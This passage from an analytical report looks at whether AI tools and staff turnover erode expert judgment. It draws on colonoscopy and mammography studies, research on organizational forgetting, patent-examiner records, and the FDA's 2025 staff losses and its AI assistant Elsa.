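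Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the result. Poland suspended its screening program on 1 January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. They may have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients may also have differed in ways the records don't show. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of them.

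The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, which makes the fall in detection more striking. It was also slightly younger, which would tend to lower detection. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.69 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), where 1 would mean no change in the odds of finding an adenoma.

The fall was also uneven. The rate of the five female endoscopists dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while that of the 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change that could be due to chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the total decline. The centers with the highest rates at the start also fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern would be expected if some doctors and centers happened to have unusually high rates in the autumn before the tool arrived.

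### Lost skill or less attention

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practiced for 27 years, and the doctors still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such a tool become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. An endoscopist who has learned to wait for the tool's marks may keep waiting for them when it is off.

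This would be a change of habit, which could be easier to reverse than deskilling. But it would do the same damage while it lasted, and it might appear soon after an oversight body introduced a tool, long before anyone's knowledge had faded.

The doctors may also have shifted their attention to other tasks. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation in a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors might spend less time watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. The letter describes this as harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the human skills needed when the tool is missing or wrong. Some figures from the study fit this more benign reading. The number of advanced adenomas per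 examination did not change, and the doctors found eight cancers in the second period and six in the first. But these findings are too rare to show whether this happened, and nobody measured whether the doctors had become better at anything else. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

The study also shows that comparing examinations with and without an AI tool can overstate the tool's benefit if doctors have already started using it. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI and 22.4 percent without it, a difference of about three points in the tool's favor. But the rate with AI was about three points lower than the same doctors' rate before the tool arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials of these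 tools may have overstated the benefit in this way. An oversight body that wants to know how a tool affects its reviews therefore has to measure them before anyone starts using it.

### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, rather than counting adenomas.

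| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' detection rate hardly changed throughout. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and without it they returned to roughly the level expected from their patients' age, sex and reasons for the examination. Their adjusted odds ratio between the first and last periods was 1.03, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34. Individually, three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better. Among the inexperienced doctors, three got worse, two stayed about the same and two got better.

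The result for the inexperienced doctors is weak evidence about whether AI slows learning. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, and the combined interval runs from a fall of about five points to a gain of about seven. An average of 17 months also passed between their work in the first and last periods. Beginners normally improve over that much time, so practice might have offset a loss from using AI. The trial had no group of beginners who worked without AI throughout, so it can't show whether this happened.

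### How far the two results disagree

The figures from the Polish study and the Norwegian trial are closer than they seem. The Polish study appears to show that AI harms experienced doctors' unaided performance, and the Norwegian trial appears to show that it doesn't. The last row below converts each interval into the detection rates it allows after exposure to AI.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
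|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Colonoscopies without AI, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| Measure | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Unadjusted odds ratio | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Later rates within the interval | 18% to 26% | 23% to 31% |

In the Norwegian trial, the 28.3 percent rate of finding a polyp corresponds to odds of 28.3 to 71.7, or 0.395. Multiplying these odds by 0.76, the lower end of the interval, gives 0.30, which corresponds to a rate of about 23 percent. The trial therefore did not rule out a fall of five points among experienced doctors. A true fall of between two and five points would fit both studies.

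The gap between the two odds ratios could also be due to chance. If AI had the same effect in both countries, two studies of this size would differ at least this much about 8 percent of the time. That is unusual, but not rare enough to establish that the effects were different.

A fall as large as the Polish one probably did not occur in the Norwegian trial. With about 1,000 examinations in each period, the trial had roughly a 90 percent chance of detecting a six-point drop, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point drop. These estimates ignore differences between doctors, and the trial's six doctors are too few to represent the profession.

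A difference in study design could also explain the gap. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI makes people less attentive, they may recover once it is gone, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. An oversight body whose staff used AI on most files and worked without it on a few would resemble the Polish centers, while one that lost access to its tool for several months would resemble the Norwegian clinics.

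The studies also differ in which growths they counted. The Norwegian trial excluded smaller polyps, based on doctors' estimates of size by eye, while the Polish study counted adenomas of every size. If doctors who are used to AI mainly overlook small growths, much of the effect would not show up in the Norwegian results. The stable number of advanced adenomas in Poland is consistent with this, since those are usually larger.

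The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked it or paid little attention to it. Doctors who never relied on a tool have little to lose when it is taken away, so the trial can't show what would happen to experienced doctors who do come to rely on one.

### Other measurements of unaided colonoscopy

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), covers a longer period than either of these. It followed one hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. According to *Endoscopy*'s *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in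 at least 25 percent of patients at the start continued to improve, even when they worked without AI, while the others showed no significant change.

An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that it comes from a single hospital, did not include beginners and had developers of the AI system on the research team. The editorial also contrasts it with a decline in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but this is wrong because all 19 of the Polish doctors were highly experienced. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide some loss of skill.

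*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a later letter, points out that doctors in the Japanese study found larger adenomas significantly more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. The patients may also have differed, since they were not randomly assigned to rooms, and cancers are generally harder to overlook than small polyps. If sicker patients were more often in the rooms without AI, the detection rates there are weaker evidence of the doctors' skill. If the letter's explanation is right, a tool can improve the usual quality score while making doctors less likely to find what matters most. An audit team would have a similar problem if its AI flagged dozens of minor discrepancies and its staff spent the day resolving them.

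There is even less evidence about people who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better quality measures in the later work of endoscopists who had trained with AI, but it covered only six people.

Sánchez bases the main findings of an October 2026 review on nine studies, of which only the Polish one is about skill retention. Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right. The Norwegian and Japanese results make a large and lasting loss of skill less likely, but none of the three studies can rule out a smaller loss.

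### Fewer readings by experienced radiologists

The largest trial of AI in this area measured patients' results, not doctors' unaided skill. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the tool determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

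With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 percent fewer readings. False alarms did not become more common. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) gives the trial's final results, which concern cancers that came to light between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the group with AI support and 1.76 in the group without it. ecancer reported this as a 12 percent reduction, but Sánchez gives a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio, so there may have been no reduction. The trial did establish that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure, where an increase would have suggested that radiologists were missing dangerous cancers.

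The radiologists in the Swedish trial were moderately to highly experienced, which the investigators named as a limitation when they published interim results in 2023. The trial is therefore good evidence that a good tool lets experienced people do more with less work. It doesn't show that novices could do the same, and the novices Dratsch and colleagues tested did much worse than veterans when the AI was wrong. An oversight body that cites the Swedish results to justify replacing its veterans would remove one of the conditions under which the trial succeeded.

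The trial also did not test how well the radiologists read on their own after working with AI. That could become more important over time, because fewer readings also mean less practice. Suppose a program screens 100,000 women a year with two readings each, and 40 radiologists share the work, reading 5,000 mammograms each. With 44 percent fewer readings, each would read 2,800. Keeping each radiologist at 5,000 would leave work for only about 22 of them, and fewer places for novices to learn.

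## Staff records on turnover and length of service

The tests on pilots and doctors measured people who stayed in their jobs. Staff records also cover people who leave, so they can show how much know-how an organization loses with them. They can also show whether long-serving reviewers decide differently from newer ones. The most detailed records come from factories, ambulance companies and the US patent office. They predate today's AI tools, which helps keep the effects of turnover separate from those of AI.

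### How fast an organization forgets

Workers get faster with practice. An engineering rule from the 1930s holds that each doubling of the number of planes a factory has built cuts the labor needed for the next one by about 20 percent. Under this rule, a plane from ten years ago adds as much to the factory's experience as one from last month. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) dropped that assumption when they studied American shipyards of the Second World War. They let experience lose value at a steady rate:

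E′ = dE + q

Here E is the organization's stock of experience at the start of a month, q is its output during the month, and E′ is the stock a month later. The share of E that the organization keeps is d, so if d is 1, no experience is lost.

*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) applied this formula to the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984. The labor needed per plane had fallen to about one-sixth of the first plane's by the 112th, then rose again although Lockheed kept building. The best fit was a d of 0.96 per month, which leaves 61 percent of the experience after a year and half after about 17 months.

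Suppose an oversight body reviews 100 files a year and keeps 61 percent of its experience from one year to the next. Its stock of experience, measured in files, is 100 after the first year, 161 after the second, 198 after the third and 235 after the fifth. The stock levels off at about 256, where the body forgets as much each year as it learns. At this rate of forgetting, a body's long history adds little to what it has learned in the past few years. If a body at that level reviewed nothing for a year, its stock would drop to 156. By Benkard's estimates, a similar pause at Lockheed would have raised the labor needed for the next plane by about 36 percent.

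Benkard thinks layoffs and turnover caused much of the loss. Production swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and a company that lays people off in a bad year often can't get the same ones back. Lockheed's union contract made this worse. When a better job opened up, a senior worker could claim it, leaving their old job for someone else to claim, so a single vacancy could put as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. But Benkard had no records of individual workers, so the 61 percent reflects both people leaving and the fading skills of those who stayed.

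Experience also carried over only partly between similar products. Lockheed's experience building the original TriStar counted about 70 percent toward a later version with a shorter body, even though it built both in the same plants. If review works the same way, an oversight body also loses some experience when it moves a veteran reviewer to a similar type of file, even if nobody leaves.

### Whether the factories really forgot

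The shipyard result has not held up well. Argote and her co-authors had found even faster forgetting than Benkard did. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to original records in the US National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards were building. The estimated rate of forgetting was then much smaller and "may well be zero". Even the original study did not find that turnover had hurt productivity. Sune and Fernandez (2009), in *Organizational Forgetting in Higher Education*, say Argote's team presumed that the way the yards were organized had protected them.

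Other economists have challenged the aircraft estimate. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analyzed costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. The three argue that Benkard's model left out simpler causes of rising costs, such as shortages of parts. Airlines with a grounded plane could demand that the factory take a replacement part from an unfinished plane. When they added such factors, they found that forgetting played a much smaller role. However, they had no data on parts shortages at Lockheed, so they used a stand-in.

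They also compared costs before and after strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal, which they take as evidence against large organizational forgetting. This provides little evidence about the effect of veterans leaving permanently, because strikers come back and managers worked on the production line during the strikes.

*Learning assessment and depreciation in learning*, a dissertation in Purdue University's library, notes that one common way of fitting learning curves finds a significant learning effect even in random data. Estimates of forgetting based on a factory's total output are therefore fairly weak evidence, and records that follow individual workers are better.

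### Ambulance crews who left and crews who stayed

David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, studied ambulance runs to injured people in Mississippi from 2001 to 2005, using records that traced each paramedic's earlier runs back to 1991. They measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at the hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Companies sent whichever crew was nearest and free, so experienced paramedics did not get easier cases.

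David and Brachet knew which paramedics had left and when, so they could estimate separate rates of forgetting for those who stayed and those who left. A company kept 77 percent of a stayer's experience from one quarter to the next, but only 37 percent of a leaver's. At those rates, about 35 percent of a stayer's experience would still count after a year, compared with about 2 percent of a leaver's. The quarterly estimate for leavers is imprecise, with a range of about 22 to 51 percent, but even the top of that range is well below the figure for stayers.

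David and Brachet attribute about 62 percent of the companies' forgetting to turnover and 38 percent to fading skills. An oversight body with similar figures would lose more from departures than from fading skills. The 37 percent also suggests that some of a leaver's experience stays behind for a few months, perhaps in routines and in what colleagues learned.

The usual turnover statistics captured none of this. David and Brachet added each company's hiring and departure rates to their model, but the rates explained almost nothing when they compared runs within the same area. They point out that a company has the same turnover rate whether it replaces a highly experienced paramedic or a beginner. A report that an agency lost 8 percent of its staff therefore doesn't show how much experience it lost.

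Estimates of forgetting vary widely between industries. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), cited by Sune and Fernandez, found that pizza franchises kept 47 percent of their know-how from one month to the next.

| Organization | Experience left after a year | Time until half is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft maker (Benkard) | 61% | 17 months |
| Ambulance companies (David and Brachet) | 24% | 6 months |
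| Pizza franchises (Darr and colleagues) | Almost none | Under a month |
| Wartime shipyards (Thompson) | Possibly all | Possibly never |

Nobody has estimated how fast a regulator loses the benefit of past experience, and estimates from other industries vary so widely that borrowing one would be little better than guessing. An organization can also lose experience quickly without its work getting much worse. Ambulance companies lost it faster than Lockheed did, but losing the same amount of experience affected their work much less. A paramedic with 50 percent more experience got patients to the hospital only about 40 seconds sooner.

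### When many people leave at once

*Turnover-induced Forgetting and its Impact on Productivity* (López and Sune, 2013) found that forgetting came in episodes, each following an abrupt change of staff, whereas the formula assumes that experience is lost steadily. The research began with a detailed case study of one organization and then measured the effect on productivity statistically. Productivity fell after the episodes of forgetting, even though the organization kept producing and should have kept learning.

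The ambulance figures give a rough idea of how much experience a team could lose when reviewers leave suddenly. In a hypothetical team of ten, each reviewer starts with experience worth 100 files. If all ten stay, experience worth 770 files is left after three months, not counting new work. If one leaves, 730 is left, and if five leave, 570.

This calculation assumes that each departure causes the same loss, 40 files' worth. The actual loss per departure may grow as more people leave, because the colleagues who could have filled the gap are leaving too. Sune and Fernandez cite Arie Glebbeek and Erik Bax (2004), who studied offices at a temporary employment agency and found partial evidence that high turnover reduced performance while low turnover was neutral or even helpful. The blog post *Organizational Memory Loss* mentions research on IT projects at 94 US federal agencies, in which employee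 turnover significantly disrupted results.

Sune and Fernandez's own study deals with expert work, so it is more relevant to review than the studies of pizza or aircraft. They studied 33 changes of lecturer in 25 courses at a management department of a Spanish university, and interviewed the people involved. On average, the interviewees thought a new lecturer needed at least three semesters to master a course. In the first semester, preparation took about four times as long as usual. The loss was larger where each lecturer had specialized in part of the course and little was written down. Courses that lost their coordinator took much longer to settle than those that lost an ordinary lecturer.

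These are estimates from 30 people in one department, and nobody tested whether students learned less. The new lecturers made up for most of the loss by working longer hours, so the university may hardly have noticed it. A novice reviewer with a fixed deadline can't quadruple the time spent on a file, so the quality of the review would suffer instead. AI could save some of that time by finding and summarizing old material, but it would help least where the most was lost, because the material there was never written down.

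### Veteran patent examiners approve more

Losing experienced people only harms review if they were better at it. Records from the US Patent and Trademark Office make it possible to check this, because they name the examiner who handled each application. An examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. Patent review resembles drug review in that the applicant wants approval and the examiner looks for reasons to refuse it.

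Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, followed 9,846 applications filed in January 2001 to a final decision. The table shows their estimates, adjusted for differences between technology fields.

| Examiner's years at the office | Applications granted | Granted patents that never met a rejection | Earlier patents the examiner cited, per granted patent |
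|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 66.3% | 10.5% | 6.6 |
| 2–4 | 72.0% | 16.5% | 6.2 |
| 5–7 | 77.3% | 21.6% | 5.6 |
| 8 or more | 77.5% | 23.8% | 4.8 |

These figures suggest that veteran examiners search less and approve more, although critics of the office had widely believed that keeping experienced examiners would lead to better patents. Easier applications probably do not explain the difference, because most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number, and veterans' applications were no shorter and did not differ in any other consistent way.

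A more charitable explanation is that veterans know where to look and need fewer references to decide. They might also be quicker to see which part of an invention deserves a patent and to get the applicant to drop the rest. Lemley and Sampat doubt the second explanation because veterans were also much more likely to approve an application in the first round, before any such negotiation could take place.

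Lemley and Sampat then looked at 2,761 applications that had also gone to the European Patent Office. When the European office had granted a patent, new and experienced American examiners were about equally likely to grant one too. When it had refused, the experienced examiners were more likely than the new ones to approve the application. Lemley and Sampat don't assume the European decisions were correct, because that office has also faced complaints about lax standards. They conclude that their data can't show which group of examiners was right.

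### Less time per application

One explanation for the veterans' leniency is that the office gives them less time. Examiners get fewer hours per application with each promotion, and the most senior get about half as many as the most junior. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used 1.4 million applications to follow the same examiners through their careers. Promotions don't come at fixed intervals, so they could separate the effect of a higher grade from that of more years in the job.

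The table gives the hours for an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. It also gives the change in the grant rate across all fields, with years of service held constant. GS stands for General Schedule, the US government's pay scale.

| Grade | Hours allowed | Grant rate compared with GS-7 |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +1.2 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +1.6 |
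| GS-12 | 31.6 | +3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | +7.7 |
| GS-14, may sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | +10.8 |

As examiners rose through the grades, they also searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most time to write. Owners were generally less likely to renew the resulting patents, and later patents cited them less often. These patterns are consistent with examiners being short of time. At the last two promotions, examiners also gained the right to sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval, so weaker supervision may explain part of the rise, although nearly half of it came before then.

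Years of service had a different effect once grade was held constant. An examiner's grant rate rose by about 8 points between the first two years and the next two, stayed level through the fifth year, then fell back to where it had started by the fourteenth. Long service alone therefore did not make examiners steadily more lenient. The early rise could mean that examiners were learning to recognize a good application or becoming less careful, but the records don't show which.

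If an oversight body brings in AI to save time and its managers then cut the hours allowed per file, both veterans and novices may approve more. The patent office's novices were strict, but they had almost twice the time, and a senior examiner checked their decisions. A body whose veterans have left can still give novices more time, but it has few people to check their work.

### Other reasons veterans might do worse

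The examiners who stay may differ from those who leave. If the most thorough examiners found better jobs elsewhere, the veterans as a group would be more lenient even if no individual examiner had changed. Lemley and Sampat found that examiners who left within about five years had not cited significantly more or less prior art than those who stayed. However, Frakes and Wasserman found that the grant rate rose steadily with years of service when they compared different examiners at one time, as Lemley and Sampat had, but rose and then fell when they followed the same examiners. This difference would make sense if the more lenient examiners tended to stay.

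An oversight body should therefore find out who is leaving. Two bodies could each lose a third of their veterans for different reasons. At the first, the best reviewers might take a buyout because they can easily find other work, while at the second, the reviewers who retire might be ones who had stopped reading closely. Reviews would probably get worse at the first body and better at the second.

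Familiarity is another possible cause. A reviewer who has dealt with the same companies for years may come to trust them, or may avoid conflict with people he expects to meet again. At the patent office, examiners became stricter with each additional year in the same grade after the first few years, which is evidence against a strong effect there. But examiners mostly judge documents, and the serial-number system limits their say in whose applications they get, so familiarity could be a larger problem for an inspector who visits the same plant every year, or for a small team that tests models from only a few AI companies.

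Veterans' knowledge can also go out of date. An examiner who has not kept up might approve an invention without realizing that someone had already published it. That should also raise the approval rate late in a career, but the rate fell. The fall is only weak evidence that veterans had kept up, because outdated knowledge can also lead to wrong refusals, which lower the rate. The risk is probably greatest in fields that change quickly. In 2001 the office's computer units consisted overwhelmingly of new examiners, so its records provide little evidence about long service there.

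Specialization may matter more than length of service. Righi and Simcoe found in *Patent Examiner Specialization* that examiners who concentrated on particular technologies granted fewer patents and made applicants narrow their claims more. Two reviewers with ten years of service may therefore review differently if one has handled a single type of application and the other has handled many. Because AI can summarize a file on any subject, an oversight body might be tempted to use its novices as generalists, and they might never develop a specialist's judgment.

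Examiners also differed greatly for reasons mostly unrelated to seniority. In Lemley and Sampat's data, the field of technology explained about 18 percent of the variation in how many earlier patents examiners cited. Adding the identity of the examiner raised this to 53 percent. By comparison, the newest and most experienced groups differed by less than two citations, where the average was almost six.

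### What output and approval rates leave out

Hours per plane and minutes per ambulance run measure speed, and a fast organization can do poor work. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) examines one of the largest wartime shipyards, where output per worker had risen impressively, partly because of more equipment. But as output per worker rose, quality fell, and ships became more likely to develop serious fractures that endangered their crews. A review body that closed more files each year could also appear to be learning while the quality of its reviews fell.

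David and Brachet cite research suggesting that people lose speed sooner than accuracy, and that skills fade most in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. If so, factory and ambulance figures would exaggerate how quickly a review body loses its judgment. The figures could also understate the damage, because people notice a slow ambulance the same day but may not notice a missed side effect for years.

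Approval rates reflect the work of oversight more closely, but they don't show which decisions were right. Suppose 70 of 100 applications deserve a patent. A novice approves 66, of which 52 deserve it and 14 don't. A veteran approves 78, of which 66 deserve it and 12 don't. The veteran is more lenient but also more accurate, with 16 wrong decisions to the novice's 32. The European comparison makes this pattern less likely at the patent office, but a manager who saw only the two approval rates could not rule it out.

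The meaning of an approval rate also depends on what happens when a reviewer does nothing. An American patent examiner who can't state a reason for refusal has to grant the patent, much as the FDA in 1960 had to let a drug through if nobody objected within sixty days. Under such a rule, a shortage of time or skill leads to more approvals. If nothing can go ahead without a reviewer's signature, the same shortage might instead produce a backlog and leave the approval rate unchanged.

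Court rulings offer a better test of whether a decision was right. In *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?*, Cockburn, Kortum and Stern traced the examiners behind 182 patents whose validity a US appeals court had decided between 1997 and 2000. Lemley and Sampat report that patents from some examiners were more likely to be upheld than those from others. But very few patents reach court, usually years after the examiner's decision, and a ruling on a granted patent doesn't show how many good applications the same examiner refused.

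## Cases of organizations that lost experienced reviewers

None of the organizations in the staff records replaced its departing experts with AI. The FDA came closer in 2025, when about a fifth of the staff at its drug center left and the agency introduced an AI tool called Elsa. Other cases come from an accounting firm, Meta, aircraft certification and the US nuclear weapons program. Some of these involve no AI, but investigators have had more time to learn what the experienced people knew and what went wrong after they left.

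### Who left the FDA

On 1 April 2025 the FDA laid off about 3,500 people. According to Pink Sheet's *US Likely To Lose Its First Approver Advantage After FDA Layoffs*, officials had designed the layoffs to spare medical product reviewers, but the layoffs were likely to make more of those reviewers quit. Genetic Literacy Project's *Gutting the FDA* (2025) quotes a STAT News report from that spring, in which former employees and recruiters described scores of staff looking for other jobs, particularly drug application reviewers. Many had been spared from the layoffs, but cuts elsewhere in the agency had made their work harder.

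The FDA's *Net Hiring Data* gives the totals for the two centers that review medicines. One of them, the biologics center, handles products such as vaccines and gene therapies. The fiscal year runs from October to September.

| | Drug center | Biologics center |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start of fiscal year 2025 | 6,044 | 1,373 |
| Left during the year | 1,219 | 325 |
| Joined during the year | 126 | 101 |
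| Staff at the end of the year | 4,951 | 1,149 |
| Left during the previous year | 287 | 72 |

More than four times as many people left each of the FDA's drug and biologics centers as in the year before. At the drug center, 746 of the 1,219 departures fell in the last three months. In Eglovitch (2025), *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*, the consultant Steven Grossman explains that these include people who had retired, lost their jobs or gone on leave earlier in the year but were still counted as employees. The quarterly figures therefore don't reliably show when people stopped working.

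The tables also count everyone at the centers, so they don't show how many of those who left were reviewers or how long they had worked there. In *Loss of experience at US FDA raises concerns as impacts felt*, Serebrov (2025) reported that David Kessler, a former FDA commissioner, told a congressional hearing in April 2025, "We've lost 1,000 person-years of expertise in a few weeks." The real loss must have been much larger, because 1,000 person-years divided among the 3,500 people laid off the week before comes to less than four months each.

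More is known about departures among the FDA's leaders. BioSpace's *Pazdur's Sudden Exit Leaves Just Three Veterans in FDA's Senior Ranks* found that nearly 90 percent of the agency's senior leaders from a year earlier had left by December 2025. Richard Pazdur, a cancer specialist with almost three decades at the FDA, announced his retirement three weeks after taking over the drug center. He was the fourth person to run it that year, according to Axios' *FDA reaches "tipping point" after high-level departures* (2025). Many of those who left took jobs with drug companies, which suggests that at least some of them had good alternatives.

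Janet Woodcock, a former FDA official who led major reforms of drug development there, told Precision Medicine Online that some expertise remained, including in clinical pharmacology and the Office of New Drugs. She was most worried about the loss of senior people who were comfortable with new ways of doing things. If she is right, a less experienced agency might become more cautious with unusual applications and issue more refusals, even if its reviewers missed more problems.

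### What took their place

For most of 2025, the FDA replaced few of the employees who left. From April to September, its drug center lost 997 people and hired 11. A presidential order had paused hiring, and according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency filled only 17 of the 44 posts it had promised to fill that year under the program in which drug companies pay fees to help fund reviews. Grossman calculated that the remaining 6,100 employees at the two centers would need to be 20 percent more productive to do the work 7,400 had done a year earlier.

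In the first year after its losses, the FDA mainly had fewer people doing the same work. New hires were supposed to come later. In November 2025 the agency said it was hiring more than 1,000 people, including reviewers and inspectors (Fierce Biotech, *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers*). A year later it still had over 1,000 open jobs and was rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). If it fills those jobs, it will have many beginners and far fewer senior people to train them than in 2024.

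FDA factory inspections are closer to a case of novices directly replacing veterans. ProPublica reported that some longtime investigators had left, leaving less experienced people to find dangerous and sometimes deceptive manufacturing practices. But the problem began before the layoffs. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA hired 105 inspectors and lost about as many, from a pool of about 230. A congressional watchdog found that about a third of the inspectors lacked the experience to inspect foreign plants independently.

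On 2 June 2025, two months after the layoffs, FDA introduced Elsa, a large language model that helps staff read, write and summarize. The agency listed uses such as summarizing reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, writing database code and choosing which factories to inspect first. It said Elsa worked in a secure environment and did not train on companies' submissions. It also described the pilot with scientific reviewers as very successful. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, quoted one reviewer as saying that a task that had taken two to three days now took six minutes.

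Elsa's disclaimer describes it as an assistive tool. Human experts must make every regulatory decision, and users are asked to verify its output. A reviewer who spends six minutes on work that would otherwise take two or three days has little time to verify it.

### The errors that staff reported

Staff disagreed about how good Elsa was, partly because they used it for different things. In Al-Faruque (2025), *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, two senior officials describe asking it who ran the agency. Elsa named a former commissioner and a chief counsel who had left in 2021. One of the officials explained that its knowledge ended in April 2024. A reviewer had a better experience after uploading test reports, asking questions about them and comparing them with international standards. The reviewer checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes.

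CNN interviewed six current and former FDA employees about Elsa. Three said it helped with work such as meeting notes and summaries, but three said it made up studies, according to Gizmodo. One employee told CNN, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa to other large language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*.

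An invented study is fairly easy to catch, because a reviewer who looks for it will not find it. Omissions from a summary are harder to notice. The reviewer who found two minor mistakes could compare Elsa's answers with the reports, but someone who uses a summary because they have no time to read the file has nothing to compare it with. The radiologists in the Nottingham experiment had a similar problem when their tool marked nothing on an image that contained a cancer.

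These accounts come from a handful of anonymous employees in Elsa's first weeks, and language models have improved a great deal since then. The accounts show that Elsa made certain kinds of error, but not how often, or whether any ended up in a decision. Nobody in these reports measured what share of the errors reviewers caught.

The FDA meanwhile planned to give AI more of the work. Walsh told RAPS, an organization for regulatory professionals, that the aim was to receive, review and approve applications in real time. In December 2025 the agency said it would extend AI agents to product reviews and inspections. By July 2026 both Makary and Walsh had left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes an AI specialist who found it unclear who now led the agency's AI efforts, though the acting commissioner said AI was still a top priority. The FDA was losing the people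 who had introduced the tool as well as some of those best able to check it.

### What happened to deadlines and decisions

The FDA met most of its review deadlines in 2025. Under the fee program, the agency aims to finish 90 percent of each type of review on time. It met all ten of these goals for applications from fiscal year 2024 and was meeting eight of ten for those from 2025 when that year ended. In its report to Congress, the FDA acknowledged that it had lost some review capacity to unusually high attrition, but said the two missed goals covered very few applications. It had finished six of seven reviews on time in one group and five of six in the other, so one late review in each was enough to miss the goal.

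The good results also cover few decisions. The FDA reported that 100 percent of its decisions were on time in its most important category, new biological products and drugs with a new active ingredient, but it had decided only 22 of the 69 applications. The other 47 were still within their deadlines, and these were the reviews that the summer's departures were most likely to harm.

Outside analysts came to different conclusions, depending on what they counted:

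| Analysis | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints News | All 53 novel drugs approved in 2025 | Two took more than 12 months, both because the FDA extended the review to assess new data |
| RBC Capital Markets, October 2025 | Decisions due in July to September 2025 | 11% missed the deadline, compared with an average of 4% |
| RBC Capital Markets, later analysis | New and supplemental approvals in the second half of 2025 | 78% on time, compared with 85–90% in the past |

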